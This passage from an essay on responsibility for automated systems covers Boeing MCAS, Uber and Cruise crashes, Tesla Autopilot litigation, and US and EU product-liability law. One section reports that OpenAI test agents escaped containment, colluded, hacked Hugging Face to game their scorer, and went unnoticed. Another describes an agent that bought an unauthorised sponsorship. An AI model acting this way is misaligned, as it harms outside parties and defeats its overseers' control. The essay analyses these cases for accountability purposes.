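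Uber also had reason to know this. In the 11 months to February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, but it rarely checked the cameras that filmed them. Vasquez deserved some blame, but the company deserved more than it got because it had made her attention the last safeguard and seldom checked that she was watching.

### The power Boeing gave its software

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development:

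| | As first designed | As it entered service |
|---|---|---|
| **What set it off** | A steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force | A steep angle alone, measured by one sensor |
| **When it could act** | At high speed | At high or low speed |
| **Most it could move the tail at once** | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing made these changes in 2016 after test flights showed that the plane handled poorly near a stall at low speed. If a pilot corrected the tail and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Two uncorrected movements could take the tail to about its physical limit. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times.

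In March 2019, The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration still listed the old limit of 0.6 degrees and did not account for the software resetting itself. The hospital committee made a similar mistake, but Boeing had less excuse because it employed specialists in this kind of analysis and had years to do it.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2012, before Boeing increased the power of MCAS, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, a House of Representatives committee found in 2020. Several Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act for it knew about the test, but none told the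 agency. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Blame initially fell on the pilots. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that crews had not completely followed the procedures for such an emergency. His claim had some basis. The evening before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But the Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor. They were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand, and they switched the motor on again.

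The attempt to blame the pilots mostly failed. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew in their report, but neither disputed that MCAS had played a central part. Two similar crashes within five months also made it hard to attribute the problem to one crew's mistakes.

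Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA on pilot training. They alleged that he hid the extent of MCAS's powers from the agency. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Forkner had neither flown the planes nor designed the software. He was the employee closest to the regulator, and Elish's theory would not have predicted that he would be the one charged.

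In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company kept to their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including about 70% to airlines that had bought the planes and $500 million to the victims' families. In 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The government then replaced the plea deal with one worth more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. In November 2025, the judge dismissed the case at the government's request. He wrote that he disagreed with the decision but had no authority to prevent it.

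Boeing paid a great deal but was not convicted. A conviction would not have settled who was responsible for the design, because the charge concerned what employees had told the FAA, not the decision to let MCAS move the tail four times as far. In the civil courts, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 and left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. No FAA official faced charges, but in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating reviews to manufacturers.

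### The manoeuvre Cruise's car made at the wrong time

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

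Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible for a driverless car. California required such cars to be able to reach a safe state after a failure, and city officials had complained for months about Cruise taxis that stopped in traffic and blocked fire engines. The rule to pull over lacked an exception for when someone might be underneath the car. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

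Cruise's engineers wrote the rule. The two state agencies that had allowed the cars onto the road reviewed Cruise's overall operation and left individual manoeuvres to the company. When Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, it estimated that without the fix a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing might never have revealed a problem that rare. A hazard analysis of when pulling over would be unsafe had a better chance of finding it, since a person trapped under a car is a familiar result of a collision.

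The financial penalties all concerned what Cruise told officials. A law firm hired to review the company's conduct found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff planned to rely on a video of the crash to show the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted it. The company paid $112,500 to one of the state agencies, $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over the false report, about $2.1 million in total. The Justice Department again agreed not to pursue the criminal charge if the company met certain terms.

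Other consequences were much more expensive. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger of the cars and the misleading account. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of at least $8 million.

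Regulators punish false reports partly because they are easier to prove. A prosecutor can compare a report with a video, but no regulation specified when a driverless car must not pull over, so it would have been hard to show that Cruise broke one. Regulators also need honest reports because they can't order a fix if they don't know about the dragging. But a company that had reported the same injury promptly and fully might have paid no penalty for the missing condition.

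Elish's theory fits this case poorly. There was no operator in the car to blame, and the company's leaders faced consequences. Cruise at first emphasised the role of the human driver who had hit the woman. That driver was to blame for the first collision but had no influence over what the taxi did afterwards.

### The test OpenAI did not contain

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured their hacking ability, so it had to permit hacking. The California broadcaster KQED reported that the models were told to hack but not to "leave the building" or break into another company's servers. Because hacking was permitted, safety depended mainly on whether OpenAI could keep the agents inside the test and notice if they got out.

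OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. The model that mainly caused the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. No customer had loosened a setting and no outside supplier had chosen the agents' permissions, which removes much of the usual difficulty of dividing responsibility, at least between companies.

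OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They had been given a score to pursue, and their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

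The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning. But their agreement with OpenAI ruled out examining how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, though it wasn't meant to establish which people had failed. The NTSB, by contrast, examined Uber's management and supervision as well as its software.

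Most of what the public knows about the human failures comes from OpenAI itself. The company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

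OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these failures. It also said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the internal review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July, so the company had a forum of a kind to answer to, but one within the company.

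State governments have been quicker to demand answers. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to be more open, and the Iowa Attorney General accused it of having "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

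On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested the technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The state considers it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In the lawsuit, the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and accuses it of deceiving people about its safety. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

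OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence to the allegation, because if every lab knew that models could behave this way, OpenAI had more reason to expect it and prepare. It may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. A stronger defence would be that the safeguards were reasonable given what OpenAI knew in June, but the alert on 27 June will make that harder to argue.

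The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true. If the public nuisance claim succeeds, it will establish liability for the decision to run a dangerous test without adequate protection, whereas the criminal cases against Boeing and Cruise punished the companies for misleading regulators.

No operator was approving each of the agents' actions, so nobody was in Vasquez's position. The on-call staff who let the test continue came closest, but public attention has not centered on them. With no operator to blame, people may blame the model instead. OpenAI's statement refers to "misaligned model activity", and news reports have described agents that "went rogue". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and their focus on the model can draw attention away from the people who decided to run the test and keep it running.

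### How people assign blame

Experiments help explain why Vasquez took so much of the blame and why Cruise's executives could not avoid it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. In the Uber crash, both made mistakes, since the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to watch the road, while Cruise had no human in the car to share the blame with.

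In another set of experiments, reported in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du described equivalent crashes to 1,045 people and varied whether the human or the automation had caused them. When the automation had caused the crash, participants blamed it and its creators more than they blamed a human who had caused the same harm, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. Elish's theory therefore seems to depend on the operator having made a visible mistake. Without one, people may blame the company more than they would have blamed a person.

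*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), by Niek Beckers and colleagues, is the closest test of Elish's claim about control. Participants recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to prevent but still held the driver mainly responsible. This is the unfairness Elish describes, and it suggests that explaining the operator's difficulties to a jury may not be enough.

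All three studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, whereas prosecutors and jurors see far more evidence and hear both sides. A real jury can also divide the blame, as one in Florida did in 2025 when it held both Tesla and a driver responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. When the studies let people blame a manufacturer, they treated it as a single party, so they can't show whether people would blame the engineers who chose a limit if they knew who those engineers were.

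A hospital should take the findings seriously before it requires a nurse to approve every dose increase. If the nurse approves a tenth increase that kills the patient, the log will show the nurse's mistake, and people will probably blame the nurse more than the committee that set no ceiling. The log would be fairer if it also recorded how many requests the nurse received that night and whether any of them showed the total increase.

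## When is a badly chosen list a legal defect?

If a tenth dose increase kills a patient, the family can sue without first settling who deserves the blame. In the United States, their lawyers would probably argue that the agent had a design defect, that somebody was negligent, or both. Which argument they can use depends partly on who wrote the list.

### A safer list that was available

American product law separates mistakes in making a product from mistakes in designing it. If someone mistypes 10% as 100% in one hospital's copy of the agent, that copy departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable for the resulting injury however careful the seller was. A list that matches its intended design but has no ceiling on the total dose can only have a design defect. In many states, the injured person must then show that the seller could have used a reasonable alternative design and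 that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some courts also accept proof that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

An alternative list is easy to describe. The family's lawyers could write the missing ceiling in a single line, whereas an expert proposing a safer engine may have to build one. It is harder to show that leaving out the ceiling was unreasonable, which courts often decide by comparing costs and benefits.

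Suppose the ceiling costs $30,000 a year, mostly because nurses have to deal with patients who need more than the agent may give. It reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million injury from 4% to 1%:

| | No ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected harm per year** | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| **Cost of the ceiling** | $0 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The ceiling prevents $60,000 of expected harm for $30,000, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

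The result depends on the yearly chance of injury with and without the ceiling, and the hospital can't check either figure. The ceiling is worth its cost if it lowers that chance by more than 1.5 percentage points, but at 4% without the ceiling, a single hospital would expect one injury in 25 years. A supplier with 200 similar customers would expect eight a year without the ceiling and two with it, so the supplier is far more likely to have the evidence.

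The value of the injury is also debatable. American awards depend partly on lost earnings, so they can be much lower for retired patients. If the typical award were $800,000, the ceiling would prevent only $24,000 of expected harm and would no longer seem worth its $30,000 cost, even though the patients' injuries would be just as severe.

The sum also leaves out the pain of patients who reach the ceiling and have to wait for a nurse. If 500 patients a year each waited an extra hour, and a jury valued that hour at more than $60, this ceiling would no longer be justified, though a higher one might still be.

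Lawyers can also choose the comparison that suits them. Suppose that also requiring a nurse's approval would cost $25,000 more a year and reduce the chance of injury from 1% to 0.5%. Approval would prevent only another $10,000 of harm, so it isn't worth the money. But the two precautions together would prevent $70,000 of harm for $55,000, so a claimant could present them as a single reasonable alternative. A court should consider each precaution separately.

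A company that does this arithmetic risks harsher punishment from a jury. In experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed the cost of a safety feature against the lives the feature would save. That gives companies a reason not to do the calculation, even though it is one of the better ways to find out that a list needs a ceiling.

### Products, services and negligence

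Design-defect law applies to products, which American courts have traditionally understood as tangible things that are sold. Software inside a pump or a car counts as part of that product, but whether other software is a product remains unsettled. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a New Jersey court had used an algorithm to assess a man's risk and released him before trial. He then allegedly killed someone, whose mother sued. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under state law because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge let a mother pursue product claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide, but only those about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. On that reasoning, a permitted-action list should count as design because it determines what the software can do.

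If a supplier sets the 10% limit and sells the agent to many hospitals, the list is part of a product. If the hospital writes the same list itself, the list is part of its treatment of patients, which American courts generally regard as a service. The family would then have to prove that the hospital was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care.

Courts often use the same cost comparison for negligence and design defect claims, but the outcomes can differ when careful people write a bad list. A hospital that commissioned a competent hazard analysis would have a good defence against a negligence claim even if the analysis missed the danger of repeated rises. A supplier that sold the same list after the same analysis could still be liable for a design defect if the danger was foreseeable and a ceiling was practical.

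A claimant can sometimes show fault without knowing how the model works. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, points out that a court can infer fault if a driverless car runs a red light. Fault is less obvious when an agent stays within its list of permitted actions, because each 10% rise looks normal on its own. The family would need an expert to explain why the sequence was dangerous.

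Neither kind of claim usually helps someone who has lost only money. American courts generally leave such losses to contracts, partly because one mistake can cost many people money and it is hard to decide where liability should stop. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. A spending limit would have prevented this. To recover the money, he would probably have to rely on his contract with the agent's supplier, and suppliers usually write those contracts to limit what they owe.

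### How courts divide the fault

American juries can usually assign each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a jury values the patient's injury at $2 million and assigns 45% to the hospital, 35% to the agent's supplier and 20% to the model's developer. If the supplier is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient loses $700,000. Some states have joint and several liability, at least in certain cases, which lets the patient collect the full amount from any one of the liable parties. The hospital would also normally pay for any share the jury assigned to a nurse it employs.

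Yao proposes using the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and dividing responsibility on that basis. Heyneman authorised the agent to seek meetings but not to buy a sponsorship. If an agent changes its goals without checking with the user, Yao would draw on strict product liability and on the rules for employees who abandon their employer's business for their own.

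This works best when the user authorised something specific. An agent with a browser and a payment card may do great harm without clearly exceeding what the user authorised. A court would then have to judge whether it was reasonable to grant such broad permissions, which it can't determine from the log.

### The roads on which Tesla allowed Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest an American jury has come to judging a permitted-action list. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control speed but required an attentive driver. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside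 the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended only for highways and limited-access roads. But the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like the one where the crash happened, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In effect, Tesla's software had a much longer list of permitted roads than its manual did.

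The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have made the software follow the manual. Their experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already did this by working only on the roads it was designed for. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in such limits, and Tesla did not reply. The plaintiffs also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, but a driver could end a lockout by shifting the car into park and back into drive.

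Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to the driver to decide when to use such features. It also had a strong argument about causation, because the plaintiffs' experts accepted that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. One also conceded that it was speculative whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. The judge, Beth Bloom, decided that a jury could still find that the design had made him complacent. Under Florida law, the defect had to be a substantial cause of the crash, but it did not have to be the only one.

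In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026), which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). McGee had settled separately.

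The percentages don't show how much weight jurors gave to the missing road restriction versus the weak monitoring. The outcome also depended on who was hurt. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person killed was the driver. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing. Tesla's choice of roads would have been just as bad if McGee had been the only one injured.

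Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments in the appeal. According to Electrek, they overlap with a state bill that died in committee in March and would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems.

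The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups defend Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that buyers did not expect the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature without others will discourage it from adding any.

They are most persuasive about automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, which could make the car brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. They are less persuasive about the road restriction, because Super Cruise shows that one was possible and Tesla had already decided, when it wrote the manual, where Autosteer should be used. Still, a restriction would have deprived drivers of any help Autopilot gave them on other roads.

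### When a company followed the rules

In the United States, meeting a safety rule usually helps a company but doesn't protect it completely. Florida law, for example, presumes that a product was not defective if it met the relevant government safety rules, but the injured person can rebut the presumption. A technical standard generally carries less weight unless a government has made it compulsory.

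Some medical devices have much stronger protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery after a doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the patient could not use state law to challenge the design, because the FDA had approved the device through its most demanding review. Infusion pumps generally reach the market through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that a pump is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most state claims against such devices can go ahead.

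If the FDA gave the hospital's agent full approval with a 10% limit on each rise and no overall ceiling, a patient might therefore be unable to argue in court that the agent needed a ceiling. As with the government contractor defence for weapons, an official's approval would replace a jury's judgement. This is reasonable only if the official considered repeated rises.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it easier for people in the EU to claim compensation for harm caused by software. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

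A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those named in the directive apply directly to permitted-action lists:

| Factor | Possible effect for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|
| **Reasonably foreseeable use** | Repeated rises count, even if the designers pictured only one |
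| **Products connected to it** | The supplier must consider a pump that accepts any rate |
| **Ability to keep learning** | Changes in behaviour after installation can count against the supplier |
| **Needs of the intended users** | A limit that suits most patients may be unsafe on a ward for frail ones |
| **Instructions and presentation** | Marketing that promises unattended use raises the safety people can expect |

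The claimant does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though a judge would probably still ask whether a ceiling was practical. If the supplier adds a ceiling later, that alone does not make the earlier version defective.

A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, subject to trade secret protections. For a list, this could include the rejected 5% limit and the tests that covered only single rises. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that disclosure could extend to messages from their own lawyers, which are not confidential in many EU countries. If the supplier withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the supplier must disclose only evidence it has, so a supplier that never recorded its reasons may have little to disclose and might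 escape the presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. An agent that gave ten permitted rises has arguably not malfunctioned, so the family may need another presumption. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. Once the family establishes that the missing ceiling was a defect, the court will presume that it caused an overdose, because an overdose is typical of that defect. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

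Companies can defend themselves by proving that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A supplier could use this defence if the law had forbidden a dose ceiling, but not merely because its agent met every applicable rule or a voluntary standard such as EN 18286. Suppliers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to maintain here, because multiplying 1.1 by itself ten times would have revealed the defect.

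If the developer of the underlying model counts as the maker of a component, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as the supplier's list. The hospital could itself be liable as a manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use or substantially modified one it had bought, provided it used the agent in a commercial activity.

When several companies are liable, the claimant can collect the full compensation from any one of them, even if someone else also contributed to the damage. Under these rules, Benavides's family could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, whatever McGee's share of the fault, but not punitive damages. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work, so a company that loses its customer database has no claim, though a family whose photos an agent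 deletes may have one.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith reported that by about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and another twelve countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

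National laws will also differ. Finland will not let companies use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier to invoke the presumption for complex cases. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

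### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The hospital's supplier could not argue in a California court that it was not responsible because the agent chose the tenth rise.

The supplier could still argue that the list did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The argument about foreseeability can come close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own, since both may describe the same events. The difference is that a supplier who says nobody could have predicted the agent's actions can be asked what it should have predicted.

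Congress has not passed a law on liability for agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026 would require consumer agents to act only with documented, limited permission that the user can withdraw, and to keep records of what they do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Those records would help a court determine what the user had permitted. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is more directly relevant because it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over unreasonable designs.

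### Should companies pay even when they were careful?

Under American "strict" product liability, a claimant who alleges a design defect usually still has to show that a better design was reasonable. Under a stricter rule, whoever supplied or used an agent would pay for any injury it caused, even if nobody could have written a better list.

Suppose the hospital adds the ceiling and the agent then saves it $15,000 a year. The remaining 1% chance of a $2 million injury costs patients an expected $20,000. Under negligence law, the hospital would owe nothing for an injury that occurred despite reasonable care, so it would keep using an agent that costs patients more than it saves the hospital. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to pay the $20,000 itself and would stop using the agent. Strict liability can therefore influence whether companies use an agent, as well as how carefully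 they write its list. It also means injured people don't have to prove what was reasonable in a field with few settled practices.

But suppose the agent also relieves pain that patients would pay $40,000 a year to avoid, and the hospital can't charge for that. The agent is worth having, yet strict liability would make the hospital give it up. The rule would also distort the choice between agents and nurses if it applied only to agents. The hospital would pay for every injury the agent caused, but only for the injuries nurses caused through carelessness, so it might prefer nurses even if the agent injured fewer patients.

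Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Existing doctrine supports this prediction. American courts impose strict liability on some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, but they consider how common and valuable the activity is, and AI is now very widely used. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

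Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, would extend existing law more modestly by treating substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. That would make suppliers strictly liable for bad data, but it would not help when a bad list contains exactly what its writers intended.

Negligence also helps accountability because a company has to explain why its choice was reasonable to defend itself, whereas a company that is strictly liable can pay without explaining anything. For an agent with a few measurable actions, that explanation is useful, and a court can judge it. The case for strict liability is stronger when a company gives an agent a browser or a whole computer, because nobody can estimate the possible harm well enough to compare it with what the company would lose by granting a narrower permission.

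### The people behind the company

These rules mostly make companies liable. An employee can in principle be personally liable for negligence, but injured people usually sue the employer, which is legally responsible for its employees' work and has more money or better insurance. The jury in *Benavides* divided responsibility between Tesla and McGee. It did not have to identify who decided that Autopilot could work on county roads, and the $243 million judgment did not require that person to pay anything. California is likewise suing OpenAI itself.

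The EU directive applies to manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, which can include sole traders. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code and is about to test a first app for other people, warns one-person firms in Austria that the new rules may matter more to them than the AI Act. A sole trader who sells an agent with a badly chosen list could have to pay for an injury out of personal savings, while an employee who chose the same list for a large supplier would owe nothing under the directive.

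## Can the individuals who approved the list be held personally accountable?

The employee who chose a large supplier's dose limit may owe an injured patient nothing, but a regulator could still fine that employee or end their career. Financial regulators have gone furthest in holding individuals accountable. The United States and Britain hold named people responsible for decisions about what a trading algorithm may do, even though it buys and sells without anyone approving each order.

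### The limit that Knight Capital did not connect

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software for routing customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new software reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

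The old code split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once the small orders had filled the large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares without retesting the code, so it kept sending orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

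Each small order looked normal, like each 10% rise in the patient's infusion. Knight had a $2 million limit on the total in the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The SEC charged no individual. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, so there was no approver to question. In March 2012, before the loss, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate on its controls that SEC rules require. It should have confirmed that the controls complied with the rules, but it stated only that Knight had processes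 for complying. The SEC accepted that the chief executive had not noticed the difference.

### Who must register in the United States

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) sets out a proposal from FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA wanted the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register as securities traders, pass an examination and keep up their training. The same would apply to anyone who supervised that work day to day. The SEC approved the proposal in April 2016, and the requirement, now part of FINRA Rule 1220, took effect in January 2017.

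Traders who designed algorithms were often registered already, but the developers who wrote the code usually were not. FINRA worried that they could claim they had no duty to know the rules their software had to follow. Its examples show whom it had in mind:

| How the firm gets its algorithm | Who must register |
|---|---|
| **One employee designs the strategy, writes the code and directs changes** | That employee |
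| **A head trader describes a strategy and a lead developer supervises the coding** | Both of them, but not the junior developers |
| **A committee that includes sales staff and analysts approves the design** | The person designated as primarily responsible for what the strategy must do, not every member |
| **An outside company builds it to order** | The employee who directs the outside company |
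| **The firm buys it ready-made** | Nobody for the design, but whoever monitors its performance, and anyone who later modifies it significantly |

The committee example is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the firm has to pick one person before anything goes wrong. FINRA also wanted each firm to have one or more people who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge the result. At the hospital, that knowledge was split between the pharmacist and the engineer, and registering both would have helped only if they also had to talk to each other.

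Six organisations and individuals commented on an earlier version of the rule. Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, argued that registration would deter good developers and leave the work to worse ones, and that controls built into the systems would do more to prevent harm. FINRA agreed that controls were critical, but replied that an algorithm that never malfunctions can still break the law if nobody built the right constraints into it. FINRA is right, though passing an examination on securities law doesn't show that a developer can find the missing constraint. Neither side had much evidence. FINRA had asked how many people the rule would cover and what it would cost, but nobody gave an estimate.

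### Whose signature counts in Britain

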